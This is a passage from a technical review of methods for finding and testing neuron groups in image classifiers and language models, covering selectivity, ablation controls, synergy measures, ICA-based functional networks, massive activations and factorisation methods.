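selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron equally active for every class and 1 for a neuron active for only one. A neuron that averages 10 for 4s and 8 for other digits has a selectivity of 0.11, while one that averages 1 for 4s and 0 for other digits has a selectivity of 1. The most active neurons for a class therefore may not be the most selective.

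In the maps of the clothing network, the regions with the most active neurons for a class differed from the regions with the most selective ones, and the pattern of damage from removing neurons differed from both. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and removing certain neurons improved accuracy on pullovers. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role. However, they compared the maps by eye, without counting how many neurons the sets shared or how many random sets would share. They also measured the effect of removing one neuron or filter at a time, so the groups on their maps are sets of neurons with similar individual effects. These measurements don't show how much damage removing a whole group would do.

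### The dispute over class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt about whether selective neurons matter at all. They removed neurons one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error. In a fully connected MNIST network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Selective channels didn't matter more in a ResNet trained on ImageNet either. Using the mutual information between a neuron and the class instead of selectivity gave similar results. They warned that studying highly selective neurons could be misleading.

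Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A channel's selectivity did predict the largest drop its removal caused in any single class. With 365 classes, a few large losses barely change the average, so both sets of results can be correct.

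Zhou and colleagues also used two random controls. First, for each class, they removed channels in the order that did the most damage. The class lost about 28 points after the first five removals and over 40 after the first ten, while removing random channels made a negligible difference. This comparison favours the chosen channels because they used labels to select them for this damage. In the second, more informative control, they removed random directions, which are weighted combinations of all the channels, instead of single channels. The largest loss for any class was generally smaller, so class information in this network is aligned with individual channels to some extent.

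A neuron's selectivity may not predict its importance well, even for a single class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a neuron's selectivity and the largest loss for any class. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out a limit of all these experiments. Removing a selective neuron can show whether a trained network depends on it, but not whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. They therefore added the term −α × (average selectivity) to the usual training error, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Encouraging selectivity made every network less accurate. In a ResNet-18 trained on small ImageNet pictures, discouraging it reduced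 average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

A network might reduce the penalty by moving class information from single neurons into combinations of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum of neurons. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, a combination of neurons can therefore be selective for a class even when none of the individual neurons is. This is a distributed representation in the sense used here, and looking for groups has an advantage over looking for selective neurons in this case.

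Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can do without much of its selectivity, but this doesn't establish whether ordinary networks use the selectivity they have. The answer may depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons does more damage in the early epochs (passes through the training data) than later. Redundancy also makes the question harder to answer. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single neurons gave the same result as in Morcos and colleagues' study, but removing progressively more neurons together suggested that selectivity is beneficial.

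The dispute also matters for Local CorEx, because a neuron's mutual information with a factor may predict the neuron's importance no better than mutual information with the class did in Morcos and colleagues' networks. Some of the neurons Kerby and colleagues deleted for each factor may have contributed nothing to the damage.

### Controls in studies from 2026

Recent studies have applied random controls to much larger networks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's prediction by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the most likely next token (a word or part of one). They then connected neurons that were often influential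 for the same prompts and divided the resulting graph into groups.

The groups are clearly better than random ones, but they leave most prompts unexplained. A group passed the test on a new prompt if removing it clearly changed the prediction, and if removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely unchanged. At least one group passed, in at least one layer, for 10.3% of the prompts, compared with 3% for random groups.

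One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues also tested the model after removing almost everything except this group in its six layers. Removing any one of the six then left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. An experiment on single neurons, like that of Morcos and colleagues, would therefore not have shown that any of the six mattered.

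Six random neurons are a weak control, because most of a large model's neurons have little influence on any particular prediction. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used larger random sets. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, it removed 2,672 neurons that have a counterpart in another model, GPT-2. This harmed predictions far more than removing equally many other neurons from the same layers, based on five random samples. The result shows that these neurons are important in general, but doesn't tie them to any particular output.

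In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control, comparing each group with neurons that are important for something else. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, they found the most influential 0.1% of neurons in six language models. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 on tasks in other domains. General importance cannot explain this difference, since every set consisted of influential neurons. Han and colleagues used correct answers to choose the neurons, so their groups are not unsupervised. But the same control would work for unsupervised groups, and Kerby and colleagues' deletions for 4s and 8s in the first hidden layer are a small version of it.

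## Groups that matter only in combination

Most of the groups described so far consist of neurons with similar activations or effects. A search for similarity can miss neurons that carry no information about a class individually but identify it together. Synergy is information that only a combination of neurons provides, and redundancy is information that each of several neurons provides separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that redundant information survives the loss of a single neuron, but synergistic information may not.

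### The exclusive-or example

Suppose neurons A and B are each active for half the inputs, independently of each other, and neuron C is active when exactly one of them is. C is then the exclusive-or of A and B, and four patterns are equally likely:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and C are both active in one row out of four, which is what independence would give (½ × ½). Their covariance is therefore zero, and the same holds for every other pair. Yet any two of the neurons determine the third. With logarithms to base 2, which give entropies in bits, each neuron has an entropy of 1 bit and the four patterns have a joint entropy of 2 bits. Hence

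TC = 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit

A linear factor model fitted to covariances cannot find this group, even with more data. Every covariance between two different neurons is zero, so the model fits perfectly with all its loadings at zero and treats each neuron's variance as noise. If C were a class logit instead of a neuron, appending the logits, as in Local CorEx, would not help, because C would still be uncorrelated with A and with B.

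### O-information

Total correlation is positive for redundancy and synergy alike, so it cannot distinguish them. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a measure that can, called O-information:

Ω = TC − DTC

DTC is the dual total correlation. It is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable once all the others are known:

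DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Redundancy dominates if Ω is positive, and synergy dominates if it is negative. Ω is always zero for two variables. The table compares the exclusive-or example, three identical neurons, and the miniature activation matrix from the beginning, in which each neuron was active for two of three digits. All values are in bits.

| Three neurons | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | Ω |
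|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Identical copies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Miniature matrix | 2.755 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 1.585 | −0.415 |

Linear models can detect some synergy. In the miniature matrix, synergy dominates, but a model with two factors can exactly reproduce the negative correlations between the neurons. A linear model misses a group completely only when no two of its neurons are correlated.

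It may still understate the synergy in other groups. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) fitted factor models to artificial data and found that models with fewer factors lost more synergy, especially when there were many variables. The paper also proves that synergy never dominates in a tree-structured model, where each variable depends directly on at most one other. Linear CorEx favours a model in which each neuron depends on one factor, which has this structure when the factors are counted as variables too.

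O-information gives only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. If a layer contains an exclusive-or trio and an unrelated trio of identical neurons, the synergy of the first cancels the redundancy of the second, and the six neurons together have an O-information of zero. Fully separating redundancy from synergy is impractical for large groups. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) report in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that a full decomposition has 7,579 terms for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six.

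### A search for synergy in digit classifiers

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used O-information to find neuron groups in 20 MNIST classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 96%. For a group of k neurons, they computed the O-information of the k activations and the correct label together, using the test images. The search is therefore supervised, unlike Local CorEx, and infers no latent factors.

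In each layer, they looked for the group with the lowest O-information (the most synergistic) and the group with the highest (the most redundant). They tried every group of six neurons (38,760 groups in a layer of 20). To build larger groups, they repeatedly added whichever neuron improved the best group so far. This greedy search saves time but can miss groups in which a neuron helps only after another has joined. That is a particular risk when looking for synergy.

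Redundancy dominated in the early layers and synergy in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early neurons detect general features shared by many digits, such as edges, while later neurons specialise in classification. However, they did not measure how much each group contributed to individual digits, so the result does not connect any group with a particular class.

The estimates by Clauw and colleagues also miss some synergy. They used a method from *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (Ince, Giordano and colleagues, 2016), which converts each variable to a Gaussian one by its ranks and then applies the entropy formulas for Gaussian variables. After the conversion, the estimate depends only on correlations between pairs, so three neurons in an exclusive-or relationship would get an O-information of zero. The method can still detect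 synergy that shows up in correlations, which is common among Gaussian variables. Liardi and colleagues calculate that synergy dominates in about 63% of the space of possible correlation matrices for three variables.

### Redundancy and synergy at different depths

Kerby and colleagues found that total correlation rises with depth and interpreted this as growing redundancy. The apparent conflict with Clauw and colleagues' result may arise because the two studies measured different things. Kerby and colleagues measured dependence among the neurons alone, for images of fours and nines. Clauw and colleagues included the label, used all ten digits and picked out the most extreme groups.

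A layer can be redundant by total correlation and synergistic by O-information. For example, suppose A and B are independent neurons, A′ and B′ are exact copies of them, and the class is the exclusive-or of A and B. The four neurons have a total correlation of 2 bits, all from the copying. But A, B and the class together have an O-information of −1 bit, so a search for the lowest O-information would select them. Adding the two copies to this set raises its O-information to +1 bit.

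Two other studies that include the label are harder to reconcile with Clauw and colleagues' result. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained ten MNIST networks with three successive hidden layers of five neurons each. For each layer, they added up the information each neuron separately provides about the digit, then divided the sum by the information all five provide together. The ratio is 5 if the neurons are identical and informative, and 0 if the information is available only in combination. In every network, the ratio was higher in the second and third of these layers than in the first.

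Ehrlich and colleagues measured how many neurons an observer must see together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. In similar MNIST networks, this number fell from layer to layer and during training. It was also lower in the later of two small layers near the output of a CIFAR-10 network.

These averages cover all the information a layer carries about the label, so a layer with high average redundancy may still contain some very synergistic groups. Together, the studies suggest that information about the digit is generally easier to read from single neurons in deeper layers, which is plausible because the output layer is a local code. Clauw and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about a layer as a whole because they selected the layer's most extreme groups.

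The pattern is different in language models, according to *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures how pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, vary over time as the model writes. Synergy was strongest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. Adding noise to the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. This fits the expectation that synergy is fragile, but some of the difference may come from the synergistic heads being concentrated in the middle layers. The measure uses no labels, so it doesn't tie the heads to particular outputs.

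### Retraining instead of ablation

Clauw and colleagues also object to ablation as a test of importance. Deleting neurons gives the rest of the network activations unlike those that occurred in training. Accuracy may fall because the later layers cannot process these activations properly, even if the deleted neurons carried nothing essential.

Gutknecht and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They computed how much information about the digit would be lost with each neuron, given all the others in its layer, and then measured the damage from setting each neuron to zero individually. The two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.72, so ablation damage reflects the loss of information to a considerable extent. But the researchers add that deleting a neuron can reduce accuracy even if the other neurons still carry all the information, as in the earlier miniature matrix example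 with a fixed readout.

As an alternative, Clauw and colleagues retrained the chosen neurons. They drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a smaller one that can match its performance when trained alone. They reset the weights to their initial values, then trained only the most synergistic group in each layer and froze the other neurons. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons ranked individually by their mutual information with the label, which they estimated in two ways.

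The synergistic groups lost the least accuracy, and both rankings did about as well as random choice. One likely reason is that a ranking of single neurons can select several copies of the same signal. In the example with A, A′, B and B′, a pair of copies is no more useful than one neuron. Searching for low O-information avoids copies, so the synergistic groups may have done well because their neurons carried different signals, whether or not synergy itself mattered. A comparison with groups chosen only to avoid copies would have been useful.

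Unlike ablation, retraining tests whether the chosen neurons can learn the task from their starting weights, not whether the original network relied on them. A group could pass this test even if the original network made little use of it.

The method is also hard to scale. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible groups, and a layer of 200, like those Kerby and colleagues studied, has about 10⁶⁰. Clauw and colleagues name larger layers and convolutional networks as the next step, but note that a convolutional channel contains many activations and averaging them would lose information. A later study, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), reduced the search by treating bins as the variables and examining combinations of up to ten.

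### Selecting neurons by mapping entropy

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, select neurons without labels. They record only whether each activation is positive or negative, so every input produces a pattern of signs across the layer. If they keep only some of the neurons, patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons become indistinguishable. Mapping entropy measures what this loses:

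S = Σ p(φ) log [ p(φ) / p̄(φ) ]

Here p(φ) is the share of inputs that produce pattern φ. To get p̄(φ), Mele and colleagues add up the shares of all the patterns that have become indistinguishable and divide the total equally among them. They then look for the set of neurons of a given size that has the lowest mapping entropy.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and only one can stay:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Share of inputs | Estimate if neuron 1 stays | Estimate if neuron 2 stays |
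|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| + | − | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| − | + | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| − | − | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Keeping neuron 1 gives a mapping entropy of 0.096 nats and keeping neuron 2 gives 0.051, so the method keeps neuron 2. Mapping entropy uses the frequencies of whole patterns, so it can reflect relationships among three or more neurons that pairwise correlations miss.

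Mapping entropy favors sets without duplicate neurons, whereas a factor model puts duplicates in the same group. Mele and colleagues built a 25-neuron network from five exact copies of each neuron in a five-neuron "teacher" network. The best set of five contained one copy of each teacher neuron. When they instead trained a 25-neuron network to imitate the teacher, its neurons were only near-copies, and the selected set had to grow to 15 neurons before it represented all five teacher neurons equally.

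In another experiment, a network with 30 hidden neurons learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial pattern, one varying smoothly from point to point and the other more abruptly. Training produced fifteen "localised" neurons, which had their largest weights on a small part of the input, and fifteen "oscillatory" neurons, which had weights that alternated in sign across it. When Mele and colleagues kept only one kind, the outputs for the two classes remained clearly separate, whichever kind they kept. Either kind alone was therefore enough for the task.

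Ordinary ablation would have suggested otherwise, because removing neurons shifted all the outputs. With the original decision threshold, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, the level of guessing, which is a clear case of the problem that Clauw and colleagues describe. Mele and colleagues corrected for the shift by refitting a single number, the output bias, and leaving all the hidden neurons' weights unchanged. This changes the network much less than retraining does, and it tests the information in the original neurons without letting them relearn the task.

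The method rarely mixed the two kinds of neuron. Early in training it selected localised neurons, but by the end it selected only oscillatory ones for sets of about ten or more. It did not use labels to select neurons, though refitting the output bias does require them.

Mele and colleagues then compared the selected sets with random sets of the same size. On the artificial task, selected sets of 8 or 12 of the 30 neurons were usually more accurate, but with 22 neurons there was almost no difference. Similarly, in a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s at varying positions in the image, selected sets of 3 to 12 neurons did better than most random ones. The method therefore finds neurons that are useful for the task as a whole, but it does not show which of them the network uses to recognise a 1 and which to recognise a 7.

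## Functional networks in language models found by independent component analysis

Neuroscientists use independent component analysis (ICA) to find parts of the brain that are active together, which they call functional networks. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, and also called the groups of neurons they found functional networks.

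Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and keep a list of numbers for each one (768 in the small version of GPT-2). In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to the list, and then a small fully connected network, the MLP, adds numbers computed from the token's own list. Liu and colleagues recorded the numbers the MLPs add and treated each one as a neuron's activation. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it has 12 × 768 = 9,216 of these neurons. They are outputs of the MLP rather than units of its hidden layer, so each one's activation is added directly to one position, or coordinate, of the token's list.

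A brain scanner repeatedly measures blood oxygen at many points in the brain. In the analogy, neurons correspond to these points and successive tokens to successive measurements, so the activation matrix has one column per token.

### The algorithm

ICA assumes that x, the activations of all neurons at one token, is a mixture of a few independent signals s:

x = As

The mixing matrix A contains the loadings. Unlike the factor model, this model has no noise term and allows at most one Gaussian signal.

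The algorithm first centres the data by subtracting each neuron's average. It then whitens the data:

z = E^(−1/2) Vᵀ x

V contains the principal components of the activations, and E contains their variances. The entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance 1. To get ten signals from 9,216 neurons, z must have only ten entries, usually those for the ten components with the largest variance.

As in factor analysis, correlations cannot determine the right rotation of z. ICA uses the fact that a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. Suppose two signals are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average fourth power is 1 for either signal and 2 for their mixture (s₁ + s₂)/√2. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable with the same variance. ICA therefore looks for directions w in which wᵀz is as far from Gaussian as possible. The FastICA algorithm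 repeats the update

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

and rescales w to length 1 each time. Here E[·] is an average over tokens, and g is a nonlinear function with derivative g′. With g(u) = u³, a direction that starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on the two signals has weights of 0.92 and 0.39 after one round and 0.997 and 0.07 after two (ignoring signs). FastICA keeps the directions perpendicular to one another, so they cannot all converge on the same signal.

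Finally, the algorithm undoes the whitening to obtain A. Each signal has one loading per neuron, and Liu and colleagues discard the loadings below a threshold. The remaining neurons form the signal's group. The grouping uses no labels, and a neuron can belong to several groups.

### Masking groups in GPT-2

To test whether the groups matter, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort AG News articles into four topics, and it reached an accuracy of 0.8614. They then masked one group at a time.

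| Group | Neurons masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.8538 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.6643 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.8391 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.8439 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.5749 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.8500 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.8482 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.7042 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.6753 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.8471 |

Size doesn't determine a group's importance. Groups 1 and 5 differ by one neuron, yet masking group 1 barely changes accuracy and masking group 5 lowers it by almost 29 percentage points. Masking all ten groups gave an accuracy of 0.5557, little worse than masking group 5 alone, while masking a random 15% of the neurons (about 1,380) gave 0.8487. Other tasks showed the same contrast between masking the groups and masking random neurons. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 0.9163 to 0.5436 with the ten groups masked and to 0.9083 with a random 15% masked.

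The ten groups together contain less than 2% of the neurons, or at most 184, but the sizes in the table add up to 366. If these are the same ten groups, each neuron in them belongs to about two or more groups on average. This overlap could be a sign of a distributed representation. It could also mean that a few unusual neurons belong to many of the groups, and that groups 2, 5, 8 and 9 do so much damage because they share one or two critical neurons. Liu and colleagues do not report which neurons the groups share.

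They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the groups and masking all the other neurons. With ten groups, or 86 neurons, accuracy on AG News was 0.6849, so the classifier did better with 99% of the neurons masked than with the ten groups masked. It can still work because the attention steps still run and each token's list still passes from layer to layer. Splitting the activations into more groups preserved more neurons and more accuracy. Keeping 830 neurons gave 0.8462, and keeping 1,606 gave 0.8613, which is practically the original score. However, the comparison lacks a test that keeps the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

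None of this ties a group to a topic, because Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy and do not compare the groups with the logits. If masking a group destroyed recognition of only one of the four topics, accuracy would fall to about 0.65, close to the results for groups 2 and 9. A moderate loss on every topic could give the same number. Accuracy by topic would distinguish the two cases and would take no extra computation.

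### Larger models

Liu and colleagues repeated the masking on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base, which have about 3 and 6 billion parameters. They prompted these models to write out the answers rather than training them for the tasks. Answers on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, are scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Qwen2.5, intact | Qwen2.5, ten groups masked | ChatGLM3, intact | ChatGLM3, ten groups masked |
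|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.7185 | 0.0000 | 0.9128 | 0.0025 |
| SST-2 | 0.8440 | 0.0000 | 0.9392 | 0.1422 |
| SQuAD | 0.2104 | 0.0057 | 0.9021 | 0.0358 |

A model that guessed on SST-2 would score about 0.5, so a score of zero most likely means that the model has stopped producing recognisable answers, not that it can no longer tell good reviews from bad. Sample outputs support this. When Liu and colleagues masked one group of neurons in ChatGLM3 and asked it to summarise a news article, it kept repeating "12,000,000" in one case and produced a jumble of Chinese and English in another. The summary was still readable when they masked the largest group, which has 4,016 of the model's 114,688 neurons, and when they masked a random 15%.

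So some of these groups are essential for writing text at all, and the scores can't show whether they also have a more specific role. A better test would compare the logits for "positive" and "negative" instead of the written answers, since the logits might still favour the right word.

When only the groups are kept, Qwen2.5's score on AG News does not rise steadily with the number of groups. It was 0.1201 with ten groups, 0.0061 with 64 groups (7,423 neurons), and 0.7280 with 128 groups (10,274 neurons), which is slightly above the intact model. The sudden jump seems more likely to come from restoring a few neurons the model cannot do without than from gradually restoring many small contributions. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, both models scored exactly 0.6913 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 groups. Calling every sentence acceptable gives the same score, so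 this result is no evidence that the groups preserve knowledge of grammar.

### How often the groups recur

If the groups are lasting parts of a model, the same ones should appear across different texts. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 texts together to obtain ten template groups, then analysed another 100 texts one at a time. They did this with news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. Two groups counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of the distinct neurons across both groups. Two groups of 30 neurons, for example, would have to share at least 11.

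Across the ten templates and four kinds of text, there are 2,716 matches in total in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5 and 19 in ChatGLM3. Chance would almost never produce a match in GPT-2, since two random groups of 30 from 9,216 neurons share 0.1 neurons on average. The recurrence in GPT-2 is real, although the same few unusual neurons could account for much of it.

The matches almost vanish in ChatGLM3. Liu and colleagues think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components per text are too few to recover them, and that longer texts and more components would restore the matches. This explanation is reasonable but untested. So far, the evidence for stable groups is good in the smallest model but very limited in the largest.

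### Are the critical neurons just the very large ones?

Transformers contain a few enormous activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting these four to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing four activations of median size did not lower it. Fixing the four large activations at their average values left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. They barely vary with the input, so the model seems to use them as constants.

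Sun and colleagues measured each token's residual stream, whereas Liu and colleagues masked the MLP outputs that are added to it. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations originate inside the MLP, so masking the right MLP output would remove one at its source. A group that included such an output could therefore wreck a model whatever else the group contained.

ICA probably favours coordinates with large values. Whitening keeps the components with the most variance, and the final loadings are in the neurons' original units. Suppose two neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with a signal, but their standard deviations are 1 and 50. Their loadings are 0.9 and 45, so a common threshold may admit only the second. Standardising every neuron beforehand would prevent this, but the February 2025 paper mentions no such step. ICA also searches for non-Gaussian components, and a massive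 activation that appears at only one or two tokens has an extremely non-Gaussian distribution.

However, massive activations are a poor explanation for GPT-2. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a range of models and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. Perplexity rose from 5.12 to 8,115 in LLaMA-2-7B but barely changed in GPT-2, from 30.22 to 30.21. They did not test Qwen2.5 or ChatGLM3, the two models that broke down completely, so massive activations could still explain those breakdowns.

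GPT-2 has another kind of unusual coordinate, called an outlier or rogue dimension, which varies far more than the rest across many inputs. The evidence on whether these dimensions matter is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that three of them dominate standard measures of similarity between GPT-2's representations, yet zeroing them in the final layer barely changed the model's next-word predictions. However, they did not use a GPT-2 trained further for classification. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained GPT-2 on five binary classification tasks and then tried to classify using only a threshold on the highest-variance coordinate. On SST-2, this gave 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the full model.

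That is close to the setting in which masking 36 neurons did so much damage. Liu and colleagues also found most of their groups' neurons in the deeper layers, whose outputs feed the final representation that Rudman and colleagues used. Groups 2, 5, 8 and 9 could quite plausibly contain a high-variance coordinate that carries much of the topic information, but nobody has checked. If they do, the damage is real but has little to do with neurons working together as a network.

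Masking a random 15% of neurons can't rule this out, because it leaves any particular neuron untouched 85% of the time and so will usually miss a single critical coordinate. A matched control would mask the same number of neurons from outside the group, drawn from the same layers and with similar average size and variance, and repeat this many times. If no neurons outside the group are as large, the experimenter could mask only the group's two or three largest neurons, then only the rest. Repeating each test with the neurons fixed at their averages would also help.

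### Pruning and recognising related models

In later work, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) did standardise each neuron before the analysis. This time they analysed units inside the MLP, one layer at a time, and removed neurons that belonged to no group. Removing 20% of LLaMA2-7B-chat this way gave a perplexity of 17.98, compared with 18.28 for FLAP without its usual correction. FLAP scores single neurons by how much their activations fluctuate. In the related model Vicuna-7B, the group-based method did slightly better than FLAP at 20% and slightly worse at 30% (25.97 against 24.76). The groups are therefore useful even when neurons with large activations get no extra weight, but hardly more useful than a ranking of single neurons. Liu and colleagues add that the groups' functions still need study, and that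 ICA, being linear, may miss more complicated dependence.

In a 2026 follow-up, *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues use the groups to try to detect copied models that developers present as their own. They run the same ten texts through two models and extract 64 groups from each. For each group, they average its neurons' activations at each token, which gives a curve over the text. They then compute the rank correlation between each curve from one model and each curve from the other, and average each pair's correlation over the ten texts. The similarity score is the highest of these 64 × 64 averages.

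| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | Further training | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Common origin, 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Common origin | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same design, trained separately | 0.30 |

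The method distinguishes direct descendants well, even after extensive further training. It is less convincing for models of different sizes, where the scores of related and unrelated pairs differ little. Taking the best of 4,096 correlations also raises every score, including those of unrelated models.

Liu and colleagues then applied LLaMA2-7B-chat's groups directly to other models. The average correlation across all 64 groups was 0.60 in Llemma but about zero in Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same design but were trained separately. Neurons in the same positions thus behave alike only if the models share an origin. This may have little to do with the groups, because a descendant inherits all its parent's weights. Random sets of neurons might match just as well, but the study does not test them. The best-matching pair of groups from LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber had no neuron positions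 in common.

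## Neuron groups behind concepts in language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a researcher can compare each neuron group with a class logit. A language model instead produces a logit at each step for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), and most concepts have no token of their own. For example, weekdays have seven names and several abbreviations, and a text about programming may never contain the word "programming". The nearest equivalent to a class is a token or set of related tokens whose probability rises, or a subject that comes up more often in the text the model writes.

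In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) searched for the neuron groups behind such concepts in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They presented the final version at the ACL conference in July 2026.

### Semi-non-negative factorisation

Liu and colleagues analysed the numbers that each MLP adds to a token's list. Shafran and colleagues instead analysed the neurons inside the MLP. Each has an activation aᵢ, which changes from token to token, and a fixed output vector vᵢ. The MLP adds

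a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

to the token's list. There is some evidence that these inner neurons are the better unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of components that could account for a model's behaviour on four tasks, and needed about 100 times fewer inner neurons than MLP outputs. The suggested reason is that each inner activation passes through a nonlinear function on its own, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output coordinates lack.

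Ordinary non-negative factorisation requires activations that are never negative, and those of language models often are. Shafran and colleagues therefore use a semi-non-negative version,

A ≈ ZY

Here A is the activation matrix, and Z contains the loadings, which can have either sign. Y contains the strength of each factor at each token, which cannot be negative. Starting from random numbers, the algorithm updates the two matrices in turn:

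Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y × √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The first rule is a least-squares fit, with a small constant λ to keep it stable. In the second, the multiplication, division and square root apply entry by entry, [·]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and [·]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. Suppose a single factor has loadings of 2 and −1, and the two neurons have activations of 4 and −2 at some token. The correct strength is 2. Starting from 1, the second rule gives 1.41, then 1.68, and continues towards 2. If the activations are −4 and 2 instead, the strength drops to zero in one step, because strengths cannot be negative.

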